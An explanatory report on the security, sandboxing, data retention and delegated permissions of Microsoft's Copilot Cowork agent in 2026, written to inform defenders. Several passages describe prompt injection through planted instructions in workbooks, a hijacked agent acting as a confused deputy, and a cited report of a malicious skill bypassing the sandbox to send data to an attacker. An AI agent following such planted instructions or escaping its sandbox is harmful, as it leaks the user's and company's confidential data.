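# Security and data controls in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent

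## What Copilot Cowork is and what Microsoft said about its security at launch

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent in Microsoft 365, the subscription suite that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. An agent is software in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out with tools. The user describes a result, such as a customer briefing with a slide deck and a covering email, and Cowork searches for the material, writes the documents, files them and sends the email. Microsoft built Cowork with Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and announced it on 9 March 2026. Anthropic had launched a similar agent, Claude Cowork, in January.

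Microsoft's case for Copilot Cowork over Claude Cowork was largely about security. Copilot Cowork would run in Microsoft's cloud, under controls that a company's administrators already used, while Claude Cowork ran on each employee's computer.

A tenant is one organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users, data and policies. Microsoft Entra handles identities, sign-in and access rules in a tenant. Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for labelling, protecting, logging and retaining data. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what code running inside it can reach.

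### How a request becomes finished files

In a hypothetical case, a finance employee asks Cowork to merge four workbooks, write a short summary of the result, and email it to some colleagues and an outside auditor. One of the workbooks has the sensitivity label Confidential. A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email that can also carry encryption and usage rights. The request is ordinary, as Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) lists spreadsheets, Word documents and Outlook messages among the things Cowork produces.

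The employee types the request and attaches the workbooks by dragging them in or picking them from OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams, where Microsoft 365 keeps personal and shared files. According to Microsoft's training page *Explore how Cowork works*, Cowork then breaks the request into steps and starts on them, posting updates in the conversation. It also draws on Work IQ, a layer that connects the user's emails, meetings, files, chats and calendar, so it can use material the employee never attached. For each kind of work, it loads a skill, a set of written instructions for that type of task. Here it loads Excel for the merge, Word for the summary and Email for the message.

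Copilot Cowork works in a loop. The AI model reads the request and any results so far, then outputs a tool call, which is an instruction to use a tool to do something such as find a file, run code on a spreadsheet or create a draft. The software around the model carries out the tool call and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. The employee can pause or cancel the task at any time, or redirect it with a new message.

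Cowork normally pauses before sending the email and shows the message in a dialog with Send and Cancel buttons. It saves the merged workbook and the summary to the employee's OneDrive.

By that point, though, figures from a Confidential workbook may be in two new files and a draft email, and one of the addressees works for another company. This can happen without an attack or a malfunction in Cowork. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on things the employee may not be thinking about, such as whether the new files inherited the workbook's label and whether company rules allow the auditor to receive the figures. It also depends on the employee reading the dialog before pressing Send.

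### The statements of March 2026

On launch day, Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, made the case for Cowork's security to two news outlets. In *Microsoft taps Anthropic for Copilot Cowork in push for AI agents*, Soni (2026) of Reuters quoted him as saying "We work only in a cloud environment", a line that later coverage repeated. Spataro added that Cowork works "only on behalf of the user", and concluded from these two points that "you know exactly what information it (Copilot Cowork) has access to". He described Microsoft as "the opposite" of Claude Cowork, which he said worked only on the device, something most companies felt "very uncomfortable" with.

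He was a little warmer about Anthropic when he spoke to Fortune. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI*, quotes him calling Claude Cowork "a fantastic tool" with "limitations" in a corporate setting. He said it had no access to a company's cloud data and raised security concerns when many employees used it. He said of Microsoft's version, "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug." Kahn adds that Copilot Cowork runs within the customer's own tenant and that enterprise data protection covers it. Enterprise data protection is Microsoft's name for its contractual commitments on how it handles business customers' prompts, responses and files.

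Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's president of business applications and agents, made the company's main written statement on security in the *Copilot Cowork* launch post. "Identity, permissions, and compliance policies apply by default," he wrote, and actions and outputs are "auditable". Cowork runs in a "protected, sandboxed cloud environment", which lets a task continue while the user moves between devices. Users see the actions Cowork recommends and approve changes before it applies them.

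Lamanna's post covers security in one short paragraph near the end, after four worked examples about calendars and slide decks. It doesn't describe what the sandbox can reach or how long files stay in it. That is perhaps unsurprising for a launch announcement, but a security team could not have approved Copilot Cowork based on the post alone.

Spataro's conclusion doesn't follow. A company that knows Cowork works in the cloud knows where its files get processed, but not which files Cowork can open. That depends on permissions, and in a large organisation one employee's permissions can cover far more files than anyone could list from memory. Anthropic, which now runs its own agent in the cloud too, is blunter. Its *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

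### The shared harness

Spataro also told Kahn that Cowork used Anthropic's Claude model for its reasoning and the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork. Kahn describes the harness as the system that lets the model use other software tools, and the guardrails around how it functions. The harness is everything in the loop described above except the model.

It is unclear how much the two products have in common, because none of the following accounts specifies the shared components. Lamanna wrote that Microsoft had integrated "the technology behind Claude Cowork". Three weeks later, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* preview post referred to "the technology platform that powers Claude Cowork" and mentioned built-in skills from both Microsoft and Anthropic. Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026) more cautiously described the tool as built "in part" with its competitor's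 technology.

If Spataro's version is right, both products used the same model, Claude, and the same harness, so any difference in security at launch had to come from where they ran, whose permissions they used and whose logs recorded them. This matters most for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), published when the company launched its own product, warned of this and described agent safety as "still an active area of development in the industry". An instruction hidden in one of the finance employee's workbooks is the same input to the model whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Spataro seems to have been well aware of the risk. Discussing Agent 365, Microsoft's separate product for governing a company's agents, he told Kahn that "AI agents are as subject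 to phishing attacks as people are".

### Claude Cowork on the laptop, Copilot Cowork in the tenant

The contrast Spataro drew was real in March. A user of Claude Cowork picked a folder on their own computer, and Claude could read, edit and create files in it. The user could also add connectors, which link the agent to outside services, or let Claude work in the Chrome browser. The files and the harness were local, but the model ran in data centres, so any text Claude needed to read still left the computer.

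This arrangement left much of the responsibility for security to individual users. Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misread an instruction. VentureBeat (2026) called the product "fundamentally a personal tool", whose security depended on folder limits and each user's judgment about what to share. For companies, a worse problem was probably that Anthropic's audit logs did not capture the agent's activity and the conversation history stayed on the user's computer. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* assessment ranked this as the most critical concern. The university quoted Anthropic's advice to organisations that need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads".

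Anthropic's later local design didn't fix this at first. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes the version current in June, in which the harness ran directly on the device and the code Claude wrote ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. That isolation also prevented a company's own security software from inspecting what happened inside the virtual machine.

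Still, there was a decent case for running the agent on the laptop, because the folder set a firm limit that the user could see. If the finance employee had put the four workbooks in an empty folder and connected nothing else, an agent following a planted instruction could have reached only those files and would have had no mailbox to send them from. The employee would also have had to send the email by hand. VentureBeat saw teams using tools from many vendors as a natural market for Claude Cowork, which cost $20 a month, compared with $30 per user for a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence on top of an existing Microsoft subscription.

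Copilot Cowork reversed nearly all of this. Companies did not have to keep a working copy of the accounts on a laptop that could be lost, and administrators could rely on policies they had spent years setting up. But the agent also had much broader access. VentureBeat reported that it could draw on email threads, Teams conversations, calendar history, SharePoint files and the relationships between them. Microsoft sold that reach as the product's great strength, and it is useful for getting work done, but an attacker who hijacked the agent would gain the same access. The tenant therefore offered better supervision of an agent that could reach much more, and which arrangement was safer depended on whether a company feared careless employees and lost devices more than a hijacked agent.

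One of Spataro's criticisms was weaker than it sounded. Claude Cowork could reach cloud services through connectors from the start. By June, a footnote to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* described a cost comparison against Claude Cowork "with their Microsoft 365 connector".

The rest of the contrast has since become less clear. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile* (2026) reported that on 7 July 2026 Anthropic brought its agent to browsers and phones and made the cloud the default place for its tasks. Convenience was a large part of the reason. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* noted that while the agent ran locally, users had to keep the desktop session active even when they stepped away. On Anthropic's individual plans, new tasks started on the desktop have also run in the cloud since 6 October. They run in a temporary environment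 on Anthropic's servers, and Claude uses the desktop app to access folders that the user has connected on their computer. If the app is closed, the session continues without access to the computer, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A large exception to the folder limit is computer use, a feature in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. Anthropic warns that no sandbox separates Claude from the screen in that mode.

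Anthropic turns cloud sessions on by default for its Team plan but off for its Enterprise plan, so a large company that keeps the Enterprise default still gets something close to what Spataro described in March. The gap in the records has narrowed, however, because Anthropic has opened session data to the interface that compliance teams use to retrieve activity (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). Enterprise administrators can now retrieve the content of local sessions, though they still can't delete those histories centrally.

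### From March to December 2026

- 9 March: Microsoft announces Copilot Cowork. A limited set of customers is already testing it.
- 30 March: the preview opens to the Frontier programme, Microsoft's early-access scheme. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), a notice to administrators, makes Anthropic's role as a subprocessor (a supplier that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf) a requirement, and tenants in the EU have to switch Cowork on explicitly.
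- 16 June: general availability, meaning that Microsoft now sells Cowork to all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. It is off until an administrator enables it. Microsoft lists audit logging among the controls in place and data loss prevention, the rules that stop sensitive data from going where policy forbids, as "coming soon".
- 17 November: at its Ignite conference Microsoft reports that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork, up from more than half in June.

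The November figure, from Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), is a count of companies, so it doesn't show how many of their employees use the product or what they use it for.

By December the launch description also no longer covered everything Cowork could do. It runs on several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Frontier it can split a task among subagents that work in parallel. It can build small apps that a team keeps using. Since September at the latest, users have been able to set tasks that start automatically when an email or a Teams message arrives, whereas Lamanna described a person handing over a job and checking in on it. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) presented further Copilot features called Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code.

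### The launch claims, one at a time

"Cloud", "secure" and "controlled" are separate claims in the March statements, though they tend to appear together and seem to mean the same thing. Some have proved more accurate than others.

1. Cowork works only in the cloud. The word "only" means that a single local component is enough to break this one. By 16 June Microsoft was offering such a component in Frontier: web browsing through an Edge browser on the user's own machine.
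2. Cowork acts only on behalf of the user. The test is whose identity each action runs under, including actions in scheduled tasks, when nobody is at the keyboard.
3. The customer knows exactly what information Cowork can reach. A company would need a reliable picture of what each employee can already open, and moving to the cloud doesn't supply one.
4. Cowork runs inside the tenant, and enterprise data protection covers it. A Microsoft product page went further in August, with "Your data stays in your tenant". For that to be literally true it would have to hold for the sandbox and for every AI model that reads the files.
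5. The sandbox is protected. This needs detail that the launch post lacked, on network access, on separation between users and on what happens to the files afterwards.
6. Identity, permissions and compliance policies apply by default. These are really three claims. The one about compliance was too broad in March if it included data loss prevention, which Microsoft had still not delivered in June.
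7. Actions and outputs are auditable. In the finance case, an investigator should be able to work out months later which workbooks Cowork opened, what it sent to the auditor, and who approved it.
8. The user approves changes before Cowork applies them. Microsoft's own wording varies here. Microsoft's overview has the user approving "each action before it happens", while Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork requires explicit approval only for sensitive actions. Those can't both be exactly right. The email to the auditor should trigger a dialog under either wording, but the merge that copies Confidential figures into a new workbook may not.

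## The temporary cloud environment where Cowork processes files

At launch, Microsoft told customers that Cowork ran in a protected sandbox but gave no further details. Some time between June and late September 2026, it added a few sentences about the sandbox to its guidance for administrators. Buckley (2026) quotes them in *What Actually Happens to Your Data Inside Copilot Cowork Runtime*. Cowork processes a user's files "in a temporary, isolated environment inside the Microsoft 365 service boundary" and uses them only while the task runs. Users can't see inside the environment, and Cowork removes it when the task finishes.

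Buckley, an outside expert who holds Microsoft's MVP award, published the quotation on 26 September after searching for a document on Cowork's architecture. There was no such document, only fragments in admin pages, FAQs and support articles.

The June version of the same guidance lacks the passage and doesn't explain where files go, although Microsoft was already selling Cowork by then. It covers plugins, models, browser use and billing, and its section on security and compliance is a single sentence pointing to Purview. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft documents admin controls for Copilot Cowork rollout* (2026), dated 19 June, sensibly recommended a small pilot group, spending limits for each user, and no browser use until someone had reviewed the policy.

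The Microsoft 365 service boundary is the set of Microsoft-run services where Microsoft's contractual data commitments for Microsoft 365 apply. Keeping files within this boundary is a looser promise than keeping them in the customer's tenant, which is what Microsoft's product page promises. A company's administrators can inspect most of what is in their tenant, but the temporary environment belongs to Microsoft. According to the guidance, Microsoft's contract still covers the files while they are there. Microsoft's responsible AI FAQ adds that Cowork can't access data from other tenants. A company should probably rely on these two statements rather than the product page's marketing claim.

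### Three places where a task leaves data

Buckley suggests thinking of Cowork as three layers that share a chat window. The first is the task, which consists of the plan, tool calls, approvals and chat history. The second is the employee's OneDrive, which holds a folder for each session with input and output folders inside. The third is the temporary environment where Cowork processes files, and it is the only layer that Microsoft removes at the end.

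Cowork deletes the working copies of your data when it finishes a task, but nearly everything else remains. Buckley notes that Microsoft's usage-based pricing also counts runtime separately from model use, retrieval and tool calls, as one would expect if Microsoft were renting out computing capacity for each task.

### The four workbooks, from selection to removal

Suppose the finance employee has two of the four workbooks on a laptop and the other two, including the Confidential one, on the finance team's SharePoint site. Suppose also that the Confidential label is only a tag and doesn't encrypt the file. If it did, the task might stop here, because Microsoft's application card lists encrypted and rights-protected files among those Cowork can't read.

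Cowork can't open files on a local disk, so the employee uploads the two laptop files by dragging them in, with a limit of 200 MB per file. The other two come from the SharePoint file picker. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), user-provided files appear in an Input folder in the conversation's side panel. If that panel shows the OneDrive session folder that Buckley describes, the uploaded workbooks now have a lasting copy in OneDrive, which the employee may not have intended. It's less clear whether picking a SharePoint file also makes a copy or only points to the original. This matters for the Confidential workbook because a copy would be under the sharing settings of one person's OneDrive instead of those of the finance site. Cowork may also fetch other files on its own, but only ones that the employee can access.

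Next, the workbooks have to get into the temporary environment so that a program can work on them. Microsoft hasn't published a diagram of this step. Buckley found partner write-ups and independent security research describing a sandbox that has restricted network access and syncs files with persistent storage. That description fits Microsoft's wording, but it comes from third parties.

The processing is mostly ordinary programming. An AI model is a poor tool for adding up 50,000 rows by reading them, so agents of this kind usually have the model write a short program. The first program might print each workbook's column names and a few sample rows. If the output shows "Customer ID" in one sheet and "Cust_No" in another, the model can write a second program to line the columns up. *Cowork Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, by the IT vendor eGroup, describes Python logic of this sort. It adds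 that skills can include their own code, which also runs inside the sandbox.

Buckley's imagined request is messier and probably closer to real life. Cowork cleans the sheets, joins them on customer ID, removes duplicates, calculates revenue for the past twelve months, and adds details from an account list in SharePoint. Each step can leave behind an unrequested table containing Confidential figures. If the join goes wrong and the model tries again, there will be more of these tables.

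Some data also leaves the sandbox during this stage, because whatever a program prints goes back to the model. The sample rows in the first step would therefore reach the model even if the rest of the workbook never did. Removing the sandbox afterwards does not affect text that has already left it.

Cowork then writes the merged workbook and the summary to the Output folder. Microsoft lists writing files among the actions Cowork asks permission for. The employee can preview the results in the side panel, download them, or open them in OneDrive, where the company's rules on retention and legal search apply.

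When the task finishes, Microsoft removes the environment, and the working copies and half-merged tables should be deleted with it. The four original workbooks stay where they were. Cowork can edit documents that a user shares with it, so an original could change if the employee asked for that or if Cowork misread the request. It can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, which limits accidents but also means it can't remove extra files it has saved there. If it saves a cleaned copy of each workbook next to the merged one, those copies stay in OneDrive until a person removes them.

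### What carries over to the next conversation

Cowork's memory lasts for one conversation, according to Microsoft's application card. During that conversation, Cowork keeps track of earlier messages and steps. If the employee tells it to stop asking about a certain type of action, that choice also applies only until the conversation ends.

The figures are still in the merged workbook, which is now saved in the employee's OneDrive. Cowork can search OneDrive, so if the employee asks next month for "everything we have on customer revenue", it may well find the workbook and use it without relying on memory.

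Custom skills also persist. Cowork stores them as text files in the user's OneDrive, up to 50 per user, and looks for them at the start of every conversation. Each skill can have up to 20 companion files. If a skill describes how the finance team likes its tables, Cowork will therefore apply those instructions, including any mistakes in them, to every later merge. Scheduled prompts also keep running until the user pauses or cancels them.

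The chat history stays available in a view called My tasks. According to Pupuweb's *MC1393468 Cowork in Frontier*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, existing history and files remain even if the company temporarily loses access to Cowork, for instance because nobody set up billing in time.

Microsoft's getting-started guide says that the company retains task logs, screenshots and outputs "for limited periods", for functionality, safety and troubleshooting, and that some interactions are subject to human as well as automated review. Screenshots come only from browser tasks, so the four workbooks wouldn't produce any. But the logs are a problem for anyone who reads the admin guidance as a promise that nothing is kept after the task ends. The size of the problem is hard to judge because the guide covers personal and business accounts together, gives no number of days, and doesn't say what a task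 log contains. A log might record only that a program ran for eleven seconds, or it might also include what the program printed.

Topedia Blog's *"Aether Workspace" in SharePoint Embedded* (2026) describes how an administrator found another store in November. It appeared in the SharePoint admin centre as an unfamiliar item named "Aether Workspace", followed by the ID of a user in the organisation. The item was a SharePoint Embedded container, which is storage that an application manages for itself, and audit logs showed that Cowork had created it.

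The administrator then tried to find out what triggers the creation of a container. Adding a test account to the group allowed to spend money on Cowork did not create one, and neither did giving the account a Copilot licence. A container appeared within half an hour of clicking on Cowork. So a user only has to open Cowork for this storage to be created, and it belongs to the application.

The Aether container doesn't clearly fit into any of Buckley's three layers. Microsoft's FAQ says that files Cowork creates go to the user's "OneDrive and SharePoint workspace", but it's unclear whether that includes the container. Microsoft blocks administrators from opening the containers that some other Copilot agents use, but it hasn't restricted the Aether containers, so an administrator with the SharePoint Embedded role can list them. A company should do this before telling its auditors where Cowork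 keeps data.

### Which region the work runs in

When an employee opens Cowork, the browser contacts a routing service, which uses the employee's identity to return the address of a regional runtime. Traffic then goes directly to that runtime. Microsoft describes this process in a list of network endpoints for firewall administrators. The endpoints are part of the infrastructure for Power Apps, Microsoft's platform for building business apps, so a company that has never used Power Apps may have a firewall that blocks Cowork.

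After that, the laptop mainly keeps a connection open for live updates. Microsoft asks companies to let that connection last at least 30 minutes. If a company's proxy server cuts it off sooner, the progress messages stop until Cowork reconnects, but the merge continues.

For companies with rules about where their data may go, "regional" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Microsoft routes each user separately and warns that the routing may change. The cluster that serves a tenant may also change. Microsoft therefore tells companies to allow a single wildcard address covering every region, and advises against allowing only one region's addresses. A German company that follows this advice can't use its firewall to keep Cowork's processing in the EU.

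It has to rely on the contract instead. Cowork follows the same data residency model as Copilot, according to the June guidance. The routing list is decent evidence that Cowork routes users to regional runtimes, but weaker evidence about where the sandbox runs. The obvious guess is that the sandbox runs in the same region as the runtime the browser connects to, but Microsoft doesn't say so in the list. The AI model that reads the sample rows may run somewhere else.

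### What a sandbox has to restrict

A model writes the code that merges the workbooks seconds before it runs, and no programmer reviews it. The model has already read files that might include planted instructions, and a skill may have brought in more code from somebody else. A sandbox therefore has to contain the code even if it is malicious.

The most basic restriction is on which files the code can access. Code working on the four workbooks should be able to access only those files and some scratch space. It should not be able to access the rest of the employee's OneDrive or anything belonging to another Microsoft customer whose task is running on the same physical machine.

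Network access matters just as much, because a program that can connect to any server on the internet can send the Confidential workbook there. The employee won't see an approval dialog, because Cowork doesn't treat the transfer as sending an email. The safest setting is no network access, but then a program can't download a missing software library or look up an exchange rate. Designers are therefore often tempted to allow a few addresses, though data could leave through any of them.

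Credentials are easier to overlook. To fetch the workbooks from SharePoint, some part of Cowork must hold a token, a temporary pass that shows Microsoft 365 the request is made on the employee's behalf. If the token is inside the sandbox, hostile code could use it to fetch email and files outside the task, and the restriction on files would offer little protection. The usual remedy is to keep the token with the harness, outside the sandbox, and pass in only the files the code needs.

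According to Anthropic, the harness in the desktop version of Claude Cowork handles files and web pages outside the virtual machine that runs the code. Microsoft doesn't say in its short passage whether Copilot Cowork's harness runs in the same sandbox as the code.

The last restriction, on the environment's lifetime, is the one Microsoft has documented best. A short-lived environment leaves less data behind, and a hostile program can't remain in it until next week's payroll file arrives. But a short lifetime does little to limit damage during the task, since copying a workbook to an outside server takes a few seconds.

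### Containers and small virtual machines

How well a sandbox separates one customer's code from another's depends largely on how the provider builds it. There are two common ways.

A container is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the others on the same machine. The programs work with their own files and processes, and the system limits how much memory and processor time they can use. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. Programs use the kernel through hundreds of different calls. If one of those calls has a serious bug, code in one container may be able to take over the kernel, and with it every other container on the machine.

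A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that breaks that kernel has taken over only the simulated computer, and needs a second bug to get further. That bug must be in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, which exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. Traditional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory, so they are awkward for a two-minute job. Small virtual machines, called microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware and can start in a fraction of a second. Providers can also run a container inside a virtual machine to combine the container's convenience with the virtual machine's separation.

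A virtual machine is a better choice than a container for running code that strangers' documents may have influenced on machines that many companies share. A well-run container service can still be safer than a badly run virtual machine, and neither makes up for a loose network rule or a misplaced token. *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, a 2026 report by outside researchers at PromptArmor, said that a malicious skill could get past the sandbox's limits and send an attacker data that Cowork could reach.

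### What Microsoft hasn't answered

Microsoft hasn't said which type of isolation Cowork uses. Buckley says a container, a microVM, a dedicated virtual machine or a sandbox from Azure Container Apps, a Microsoft cloud service, would all fit. Buckley acknowledges that this list came from asking Copilot, so it isn't evidence that Cowork uses any of them.

The closest analogy in Microsoft's own documentation is Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python code written by a model. In the version that Microsoft offers developers through Azure Container Apps, each session runs in its own sandbox based on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, so it has the stronger kind of separation. A session persists between calls, so a second program can use a table that the first one made, and it ends after a period of inactivity. Microsoft therefore already builds and sells this kind of environment, but Cowork may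 use the same service, a related one or something quite different.

Microsoft also hasn't said how often Cowork gets a fresh environment, which could be for each task, each user message, or each tool call. If one environment lasts the whole task, the cleaned tables are still there when the employee asks for an extra column, so Cowork can answer quickly. But hostile code from the first workbook is also still there when Cowork opens the fourth. A fresh environment for each tool call would remove that code after one step, but Cowork would have to reload the workbooks each time or save the half-finished tables between calls. Saving them would put intermediate data in lasting storage, which a temporary environment is supposed to avoid. Subagents raise the same issue, since they could share one sandbox or have one each.

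It is also unclear when a task counts as finished. If the finance employee leaves the email waiting for approval overnight and presses Send the next morning, the task arguably isn't finished until then, so the four workbooks might stay in the sandbox overnight. Or Microsoft might shut the sandbox down as soon as the code stops running and treat only the chat as still open. The employee could also pause the task and forget about it. Microsoft's passage allows for any of these possibilities because it gives no maximum lifetime for the sandbox.

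Whether the data is fully erased is the hardest of these questions to settle from outside Microsoft. Removing a computing environment can mean that Microsoft overwrites its disk, destroys the key to an encrypted disk, or just marks the space as free for reuse. Any of these could be acceptable if Microsoft's other controls are good, but they aren't equally strong, and a bank or a hospital would normally ask which one a supplier uses. It would also ask about copies made during processing. Cloud services often save a crash report when a program fails, and the report can contain whatever the program had in memory. If the merge crashed, the report could include rows from the Confidential workbook.

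## Whose permissions Cowork uses and what it can therefore reach

Cowork signs in through Microsoft Entra as the employee who gave it the task, not with an account of its own, so it can open only what that employee can open. Engineers call this delegated access. Microsoft's training page *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* states, "If you can't see a file, neither can Cowork."

Cowork uses the employee's identity. Autopilot, Microsoft's always-on agent, instead has its own identity, with rights that an administrator sets. Microsoft began rolling out Autopilot to Frontier customers in November (Microsoft, 2026).

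This also seems to apply when the user is away. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, every action Cowork takes is "authorized through your Microsoft 365 account", and the document lists no exception for scheduled prompts. A briefing scheduled for six in the morning should therefore run with the employee's access. At least on paper, this supports Spataro's claim that Cowork works only on behalf of the user.

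### The check on one SharePoint file

Suppose Cowork needs the Confidential workbook on the finance team's SharePoint site. When the employee signed in, Entra confirmed who they were, applied the company's sign-in rules and issued a token that identifies the employee and the tenant. The AI model outputs a tool call to open the workbook, and Cowork's software sends the request, with a token, to Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data.

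SharePoint then checks whether the employee can open the workbook. Most files inherit their permissions from their folder, which inherits them from the site, so SharePoint looks for the employee, or a group the employee belongs to, in the site's list of permitted people. The finance team's group has access, so SharePoint returns the file. If somebody had restricted the workbook to the finance director, SharePoint would refuse, and Cowork would get an error.

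Delegated access is normally also limited by what the company and Microsoft allow the app itself to do, so a request succeeds only if both the app and the user have the necessary right. But Cowork can read and send email, post in Teams and edit files, so its own rights must be broad, and in practice the employee's permissions are what limit it.

SharePoint checks only the token and the permissions, regardless of which file the model requests or why. This is the design's main strength, because no prompt can change the result of the check.

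Search follows the same rule and leaves out files the employee can't open. Microsoft warns that results also depend on what its search index contains, so search can miss files the employee can open.

Microsoft also commits to tenant isolation, which means that Cowork can't access other tenants' data. If the outside auditor's firm also uses Microsoft 365, the finance employee's Cowork can't open the firm's files, and the auditor's Cowork can't search the finance site. Taken literally, the commitment also covers guest accounts. Many employees can open files as guests in a client's Teams, but their Cowork shouldn't be able to. Tenant isolation doesn't protect data that an employee sends out, such as the figures in the email to the auditor, which end up in another company's mailbox.

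### Rights the user lacks and rights the user has

In its application card for Cowork, Microsoft says that these permission boundaries prevent privilege escalation, which means gaining rights the user doesn't have. An intern who can't open the payroll file can't get it through Cowork, and neither can an attacker who has planted an instruction in the intern's documents. Many older automation tools lack this protection because they run under a single account with broad access, so anyone who can give the tool an order can use that account's rights.

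Microsoft also tested whether people could manipulate Cowork into bypassing permission boundaries. The card describes the method but gives no scores, so it's hard to tell how demanding the tests were.

Inherited permissions don't prevent misuse of the rights the user already has, because SharePoint checks who is requesting a file but not why. The finance task needs four workbooks, but the employee's access also covers a mailbox, years of Teams chats and every other file on the finance site. Cowork could reach all of these if it misread the request or followed a planted instruction. In the second case, it would be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else. Permissions can't solve either problem, so Cowork has to rely on other defences, mainly approval prompts.

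Employees might also misuse Cowork themselves. Someone about to leave for a competitor could ask it to gather every pricing document they can open, and each request would pass SharePoint's permission check.

### Whether a company knows what is within reach

Spataro inferred that because Cowork works only for the user, a company knows exactly what the agent can reach. SharePoint can always determine whether a particular employee has access to a particular file. But a company with 5,000 employees and 10 million files has 50 billion such combinations, and nobody deliberately set the permissions for most of them. Those permissions result from group memberships, site settings and sharing links that have accumulated over years.

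Syskit, which sells Microsoft 365 governance software, came close to testing the inference directly when it surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). In the survey, 83% said they always knew exactly who could see their sensitive data, but only 4% could give an outside auditor a full access report within an hour, and 55% would need at least a day.

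An hour is a demanding deadline. A company that needs a day can still find out, but Cowork may already be running before the company "knows exactly". Only 43% of respondents had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools.

The underlying problem is usually called oversharing, which means that files are open to more staff than anyone intended. In Syskit's survey, 41% of organisations left SharePoint sites open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Nearly half named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern. If a site has no owner, probably no one will notice that the whole company can read it.

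One weak spot Syskit identifies is that 9% of respondents let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. If colleagues share an agent that has its creator's permissions, they may see files that only the creator should see. Cowork also uses a person's permissions, but it avoids this problem because they belong to the person giving it instructions.

### Evidence that oversharing causes harm

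Oversharing is much older than AI. The Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 3 December 2026) explains why agents make it worse. In the TikTok sketch, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February.

Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access. He argued that companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, and that agents don't get tired or frustrated. A salary spreadsheet on a badly configured site might have stayed private for ten years because nobody wanted to click through 3,000 folders.

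Zenity sells software that monitors agents, and Bargury gave Fortune no numbers or specific cases. Microsoft is probably a better source, because it has little to gain from exaggerating the problem. John notes that Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot rollout and publishes a plan for fixing it.

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), a press release from July, reports that 66% of surveyed organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the United States. The release doesn't explain how CoreView recruited them.

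CoreView sells a product for finding and fixing SharePoint permissions, and its chief executive promotes the product in the same release. "Delayed or cancelled" is also a broad category that includes both a company that waited a month and one that gave up.

Despite their apparent conflict, the 66% and Syskit's finding that 76% of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data could both be roughly right if many companies ran a pilot and then postponed the wider launch. Demand for Copilot has not collapsed. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, cites Microsoft's figure of over 30 million paid licences, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's installed base, and says that adoption is accelerating.

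Sources also report another of the survey's figures differently. CoreView's release says that 73% are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally, and *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks* (Mitchell, 2026) interprets the figure the same way. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) instead presents it as the share of delaying or cancelling organisations that gave this kind of concern as their reason. Either way, the figure measures concern, not the number of leaks.

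CoreView asked about Copilot, Syskit asked about AI tools used on Microsoft 365 data, and Bargury was talking about agents in general, so none of these findings is specific to Cowork. The permissions problem should still apply to Cowork because, according to Microsoft's training page, it operates within the same security boundaries as the rest of Copilot.

A wrong permission could have worse consequences with Cowork, because Cowork could pass the information on to people whose own permissions are correct. In the sketch, Copilot shows Brenda a file that she could technically have opened herself. Cowork could put the same information in a slide deck and, if she approved the email without reading the deck closely, send it to twelve colleagues who never had access to the file.

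### Reducing what Cowork can reach

Because Cowork inherits the employee's permissions, the most reliable way to keep it out of a file is to deny the employee access to that file. Redmond, an independent Microsoft 365 expert, writes that permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, but that companies now have far better tools for managing them. Many of these tools are in SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of administrator tools that a company gets with its first assigned Copilot licence, according to the consultancy EPC Group.

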